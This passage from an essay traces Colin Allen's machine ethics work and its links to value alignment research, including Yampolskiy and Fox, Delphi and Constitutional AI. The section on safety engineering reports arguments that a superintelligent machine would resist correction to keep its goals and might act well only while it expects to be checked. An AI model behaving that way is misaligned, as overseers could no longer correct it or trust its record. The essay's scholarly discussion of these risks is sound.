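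The wheelchair also suggests the best reply, which is that how a machine acquires a habit and what justifies the habit are separate questions. A parent who rewards a child for sharing is not arguing that sharing is right because it gets rewarded. A bottom-up designer can use a moral theory to decide what to reward, as Allen, Smit and Wallach had allowed. Kim and colleagues accepted that such training is useful in practice but denied that it amounts to genuine ethical reasoning. They may be right, but the aim in both 2005 and 2006 was for a machine to act as if it were a moral agent, which does not require genuine ethical reasoning.

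By 2021, Kim and colleagues had softened the objection, writing that bottom-up learning does not automatically commit the fallacy, particularly if ethical principles validate the norms the machine learns. This is close to Allen's hybrid, in which the machine checks its trained reactions against principles. The objection is still strong against a machine that copies whatever most people do, and against anyone who offers its behaviour as proof of what is right.

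Some people have concluded that machine ethics has to be top-down, or at least not purely bottom-up. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) reports this argument and then asks where the moral axioms should come from. Many existing systems contain specific rules such as "do not lie", which their designers took from their own moral intuitions and which the machine cannot criticise. Top-down designers therefore have to justify their starting point too, and the gap between "is" and "ought" does not justify it. The paper's remedy is to formalise Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same principle, since this test does not command or forbid any particular act. People are still working on the 2000 paper's question about Kant.

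Allen and colleagues had anticipated a related complaint in 2006, that bringing psychology into machine ethics confuses the ethics people have with the ethics they should have. They replied that ignoring psychology would be premature, because emotional reactions may be crucial to normal moral development. This is a fair defence of studying how people learn morality, but it does not help a designer decide which parts of what people learn are worth copying.

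### Does "hybrid" exclude anything?

Almost every practical system combines rules and learning. A rule against hitting pedestrians is useless to a car that has not learned to recognise them, and a learning system needs somebody to choose its goal. Kim and colleagues similarly conceded that no working system is a perfect example of either the machine-learning or the logic-based type. If any mixture counts as a hybrid, nearly every system is one, and engineers learn very little from the label.

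But Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, found too few researchers working on hybrids. They replaced the three categories with a continuum from morality that designers impose entirely to morality that a machine infers entirely from human behaviour, with hybrids in the middle. Both findings can be right, because Tennant and colleagues were asking where a machine's moral standards come from. A car with learned vision and a fixed rule about pedestrians combines techniques, but its designers imposed all of its moral standards.

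Allen's own version is narrower still, as his comparison with the roboticist Ronald Arkin shows. Arkin designed a control system for military robots that includes an "ethical governor", which checks an action immediately before the robot takes it, and an "ethical adaptor", which updates the robot's constraints if a review finds that the robot broke a rule. Allen saw considerable similarity to his own hybrid, especially in the adaptor. The important difference was that Arkin treated the rules, such as the Geneva Conventions, as known and fixed. Arkin could do this because he considered only robots on a well-defined battlefield, facing identifiable enemies. Allen wanted a machine that could also reinterpret or revise its principles.

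That strict definition of "hybrid" excludes a learned system with a fixed filter on its actions, and probably the kidney exchange too, since the algorithm does not review its own priorities. Allen himself thought a system that met the definition was close to science fiction. Such a system may also be less safe, because a robot that can revise its principles can also make them worse.

Kim and colleagues also call their proposal a hybrid, but they give learning a much smaller role. They start from ethical principles and derive a factual test for each plan of action. For example, if the principle is to do the most good, a plan to stop for the stranger passes only if stopping would do at least as much good as walking on. Machine learning can help estimate whether that is true, but it does "none of the normative work". The robot would use what it had learned to judge how badly the stranger was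 hurt and how long the insulin could wait. In Allen's proposal, what the robot learned would also change how readily it stops and, occasionally, the principle by which it judges whether stopping was right.

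## What value alignment research took from this work and what it left out

Value alignment is research on making AI systems act in accordance with human values or intentions. It overlaps heavily with machine ethics but has a different history. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) quotes an early version of the problem from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Many later researchers came to the subject because they feared machines far more intelligent than humans, whereas Allen started from trains, credit cards and hospital software. This difference largely explains why two separate literatures developed.

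### Superintelligence and safety engineering

In 2006, Allen and colleagues wrote that "we're not futurists" and that they did not know whether the apparent barriers to AI were real or illusory. Yet they also stated that advanced robots would not "enslave or exterminate us". Since they did not know how capable machines would become, they had little basis for ruling out what the most capable ones might do.

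In 2011 Allen wrote, "I am skeptical about the Singularity," meaning the predicted moment when machines suddenly surpass human intelligence. In the online discussion that followed, he said he was looking only five to ten years ahead. He described applied ethicists who had focused so much on human cloning that they missed the problems of implanting many embryos at once, until a woman gave birth to octuplets. He thought people should consider both near and distant problems, but that the near ones were getting too little attention. This is a reasonable case for his choice of subject, and it does not depend on superintelligence being impossible. Wallach recalled in the Carnegie Council podcast that critics had called it a failure of imagination to leave out machines at least as smart as people.

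Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wanted a different field. In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering: Why machine ethics is a wrong approach*, he called attempts to let machines make ethical decisions misguided. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) set out the argument at more length in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*. They complained that machine ethics dealt only with machines of roughly human intelligence or below. Law, trade and the fear of punishment help to keep people in check, but a much more powerful machine could evade punishment and would need nothing people could offer. It could also find ways round any simple rule.

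Such a machine would also try to keep its existing goals, because changing a goal makes achieving the original one less likely. Yampolskiy and Fox borrowed an example from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on the dangers of superintelligence. Gandhi, who does not want to kill anyone, refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he knows that he would then probably kill people. A machine with bad goals would resist correction for the same reason. Yampolskiy and Fox concluded that designers must give the machine good goals from the start, and preferably prove that it will keep them while it improves itself.

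This conflicts with Allen's hybrid, which can revise its own principles. A household robot that revises a principle badly may ignore a stranger who needs help, but its owner can send it back for repair, while there may be no chance to repair a machine that nobody can control. Yampolskiy and Fox would therefore have seen as a danger the feature that Allen thought set his hybrid apart.

Yampolskiy and Fox cited the 2000 paper's worry that humans are a poor moral standard, and objected that a machine could pass the moral Turing Test by predicting people's answers without any motivation to act on them. This objection, like Thomas and Hussain's similar one, is weaker against the version of the test in which judges read about the machine's conduct. But Yampolskiy and Fox also pointed out that a superintelligent machine might convincingly signal a benevolence it does not have. The judges could then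 read accurate descriptions of many good actions, all of which the machine performed while it expected somebody to check.

Yampolskiy and Fox's general criticism fits Allen less well. They wrote that most papers in machine ethics did little more than argue about which school of ethics to implement, but Allen had argued that no single school would be enough. Safety engineering also faces his question, because somebody still has to write human values down or find a way for the machine to learn them. Yampolskiy and Fox wanted machines that maximise those values, which they described as complex, inconsistent and different from one society to another.

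AI progress since then has weakened parts of both positions. In the 2011 discussion, Allen said that the best Go programs played like advanced amateurs, and that it was an open question whether available methods could match the best humans. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In 2022 Allen called GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, "hopeless" when left to run, because it rambled and contradicted itself without noticing. This was fair to say of GPT-3, but current models write and revise long documents and can work for hours on a programming task without help. Anyone looking five to ten years ahead now has to take the possibility of superintelligence seriously.

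Yampolskiy and Fox were therefore right that researchers should prepare for machines more capable than people, but their remedy has done less well. They expected that designers could build an AI from scratch so that others could review its source code for trustworthiness, and perhaps prove that it was benevolent. The leading systems are instead neural networks trained largely on human writing. Their behaviour depends on vast quantities of learned numbers, and nobody can yet prove that such a system has good values or will keep them. Companies train their models on examples and human ratings and then test the results, which is much closer to the bottom-up approach than to a proof.

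### Citations in the alignment literature

Some alignment researchers have read Wallach and Allen. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and reported that the ideas in *Moral Machines* "were cited frequently". They called the book one of the earliest reviews of how to embed human values in AI. They also sorted passages from the papers into six themes, and a paper with Allen as first author tops their list for the theme of how humans and machines learn and reason about values.

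"Frequently" is vague, however, and the method probably helped Allen a little. McKinlay and colleagues searched only the Scopus database, for English-language papers it classed as computer science. They also searched for topics such as virtue ethics and the social contract, which would tend to bring in work on machine ethics. Of the 734 papers they found, 128 passed the first screening, and they added 44 from those papers' bibliographies. They then analysed 85 of the 172 in full, favouring papers about implementation, and one person did all the coding.

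The search also stopped at November 2023 and included only papers in their final published form. Much of the work on aligning large language models is more recent or first appeared as preprints. The review is therefore good evidence that academic writers on value alignment know the book, but weaker evidence about whether the people who train the leading models do.

The same review shows how much of the field has other origins. Some researchers define value alignment as coordinating the objectives of humans and machines, and McKinlay and colleagues thought this definition probably came from an influential paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In that approach, a robot tries to serve a person's goal without knowing exactly what it is, and infers it partly from what the person does. This is bottom-up in Allen's sense, but it grew out of research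 on inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour.

McKinlay and colleagues also considered machine autonomy one of the main reasons people study alignment, partly because designers cannot anticipate every situation. Allen, Wallach and Smit had based their 2006 argument on nearly the same point, but McKinlay and colleagues credited it to Yudkowsky, who called the problem "unforeseen instantiation". Allen and his co-authors were thinking of machines built by hundreds of engineers, none of whom understands the whole, while Yudkowsky was thinking of a powerful machine that finds a solution nobody had imagined. This difference looks more like a sign of independent discovery than of a missing credit.

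### Delphi

Allen's clearest dispute with researchers who train language models was over Delphi, a model that the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle released in October 2021. The institute takes its name from Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and has no connection with Colin Allen. (Wallach wrongly credited the model to OpenAI in the 2022 podcast.)

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) built Delphi from a language model already trained to answer common-sense questions. They trained it further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a set of 1.7 million moral judgements they compiled from five existing datasets. Many of the situations came from an advice column and a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and online workers supplied many of the judgements. Users could ask Delphi to judge a situation, accept or reject a moral statement, or compare two actions. It answered that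 killing a bear is okay to save your child but bad if done to please your child.

Human evaluators accepted 92.1% of Delphi's answers about described situations. GPT-3 scored 52.3% without any examples and 83.9% after extensive work on its prompts. The test situations came from the same collection as the training data, so the result mainly shows how well Delphi had learned to predict judgements of that kind. On a harder set of 2,160 examples from elsewhere, Jiang and colleagues found that a wide gap remained between the model and people. Some of Delphi's mistakes were odd, such as judging it just as rude to run a blender at 3 p.m. as at 3 a.m.

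Allen and his colleague Brett Karlan criticised Delphi in Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. When they asked about spending money on Christmas presents for one's own children, Delphi rated $15 as reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. An early version had also classed violently mashing potatoes to feed one's children as immoral, and visitors to the website easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers. Allen and Karlan thought that anybody who remembered Microsoft's chatbot Tay should have expected this. Allen also described to Delphi a system that gives moral judgements online about ordinary users' scenarios, and soon got the answer that releasing one was not acceptable.

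The article also accused the Delphi team of a "lack of basic scholarship", and the charge is mostly correct. The 2021 preprint does call the application of ethical theories to complex situations "arbitrary and simplistic". It contrasts top-down with bottom-up approaches without citing Allen or Wallach, although it cites James Moor's paper from the same 2006 journal issue as "Why Machine Ethics?". Allen and Karlan went slightly too far in saying that the terms originate in work on machine morality, because engineers and psychologists had used them long before. The Delphi team could have picked them up without reading any machine ethics.

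In the podcast, Allen added that the team "completely failed to consider" a hybrid. This describes the preprint's argument fairly, since it treats prescriptive rules and people's judgements of particular cases as alternatives and chooses the judgements. Its thirteen open questions for future research include how to control the model more finely, but none is about combining the model with stated principles. The preprint does leave a little room for this, since it says a machine ethics system should analyse a situation using "(implicit or explicit) ethical theories".

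Allen was less fair about the warnings. He correctly said that the team had to add disclaimers to the website after the release, but they had already stated in the preprint that nobody should use Delphi for moral advice. Jiang and colleagues had also tested Delphi's answers about the human rights of some 200 social groups and reported failures, particularly over poor and homeless people. They knew about many of the model's faults, but they seem to have misjudged what would happen when they put it on a public website, where most visitors would never read the paper.

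*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) makes a more philosophical criticism. It accepts that a collection of people's judgements may be useful for describing their morality, but objects to Delphi's use of them to judge new cases. One of Delphi's answers, for example, was that pregnant women should not drink coffee, while American obstetricians recommend moderate consumption. Kim and colleagues had found the same gap between "is" and "ought" in bottom-up learning.

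By 2025 the Delphi team had come to favor hybrid systems. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues argued in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025) that machines need bottom-up learning to capture the details of situations, and top-down constraints to correct the prejudices that crowdworkers share. The paper includes two experiments with hybrid systems, and its authors now included a philosopher, Regina Rini. Allen's charge was about right in 2021 but does not apply to the later paper.

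Allen and Karlan's article may have contributed to this change, but other people had criticised Delphi too, and the 2025 paper presents the idea mainly as John Rawls's. In 1951 Rawls proposed looking for moral principles in people's judgements about many cases. He later argued that ethics has to "work from both ends", so that principles can also correct judgements. Jiang and colleagues added that their position was in line with arguments from robotics, a description that would fit *Moral Machines*, and that Delphi supplies only the bottom-up half. Allen's hybrid still differs from Rawls's method, in which a person goes back and forth between cases and principles, because Allen wanted the machine to do this itself.

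The 2025 paper also reported that Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgements 92.8% of the time, against 79.5% for GPT-4, and concluded that AI systems need explicit moral teaching. The comparison favoured Delphi, which had trained on a huge number of examples from the same collection, while GPT-4 had received none. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* gives another reason to doubt the conclusion. It describes a method in which a model labels moral statements itself, searching for labels that are logically consistent and help to predict one another. Four openly available models reached at least 81% on a sample of 2,024 yes-or-no items from the Norm Bank, doing about as well as, or better than, the same models trained on human labels. Ordinary text apparently teaches a model much of what crowdworkers think about right and wrong, though this does not show that the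 crowdworkers are correct.

### Missing credit and independent rediscovery

That 2026 paper credits the three-way division to the 2025 Delphi paper and cites nothing by Allen or Wallach. The Delphi paper is recent, appeared in a prominent journal and discusses all three approaches, so a researcher who first met the scheme there would naturally cite it. This case shows that researchers can use the scheme without crediting the people who proposed it, but it does not show that alignment researchers in general have forgotten the 2005 paper. McKinlay and colleagues' review suggests that many have not.

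Value alignment researchers may therefore have drawn on this work without citing it, or they may have reached the basic idea independently, since anyone who finds rules too rigid and examples too unreliable is likely to try using both. Establishing influence would require a citation, an acknowledgement, or some feature too particular for two groups to have invented separately.

Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, illustrates the difficulty. People write a list of principles, and a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to them. The model then trains on the improved answers, and later on its own comparisons of which answer follows the principles better. This joins stated principles to learned behaviour, so it is a hybrid in the broad sense of the 2005 paper. It also resembles the review step in Allen's version, because the model examines a response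 after producing it and the result changes its later responses. However, Allen wanted his hybrid to revise its principles, which the model does not do.

The resemblance between Constitutional AI and *Moral Machines* is poor evidence of influence on its own, because an engineer could have developed Constitutional AI without having heard of the book. AI companies were already training models on human ratings of their answers. Those ratings are expensive to collect, and a model given a list of principles can do some of the rating itself.

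Alignment research has paid less attention to Allen's work on the people a machine affects but does not serve. Gabriel and Ghazavi observed that most technical discussion of alignment imagines one person and one AI system. In that setting, the household robot succeeds if it brings the shopping as its owner wishes, and the stranger who has fallen in the street matters only if the owner cares about him. Allen, Wallach and Smit had made such people central in 2006, through their examples of the stranger and the workers on the railway line. Companies now train their models to refuse many requests that would harm others, so practice is broader than the two-party setting. But somebody has to decide how much the stranger's interests count against the owner's. Allen and his co-authors had left that question open, and fifteen years later Gabriel and Ghazavi were still asking who has the right to choose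 the values.
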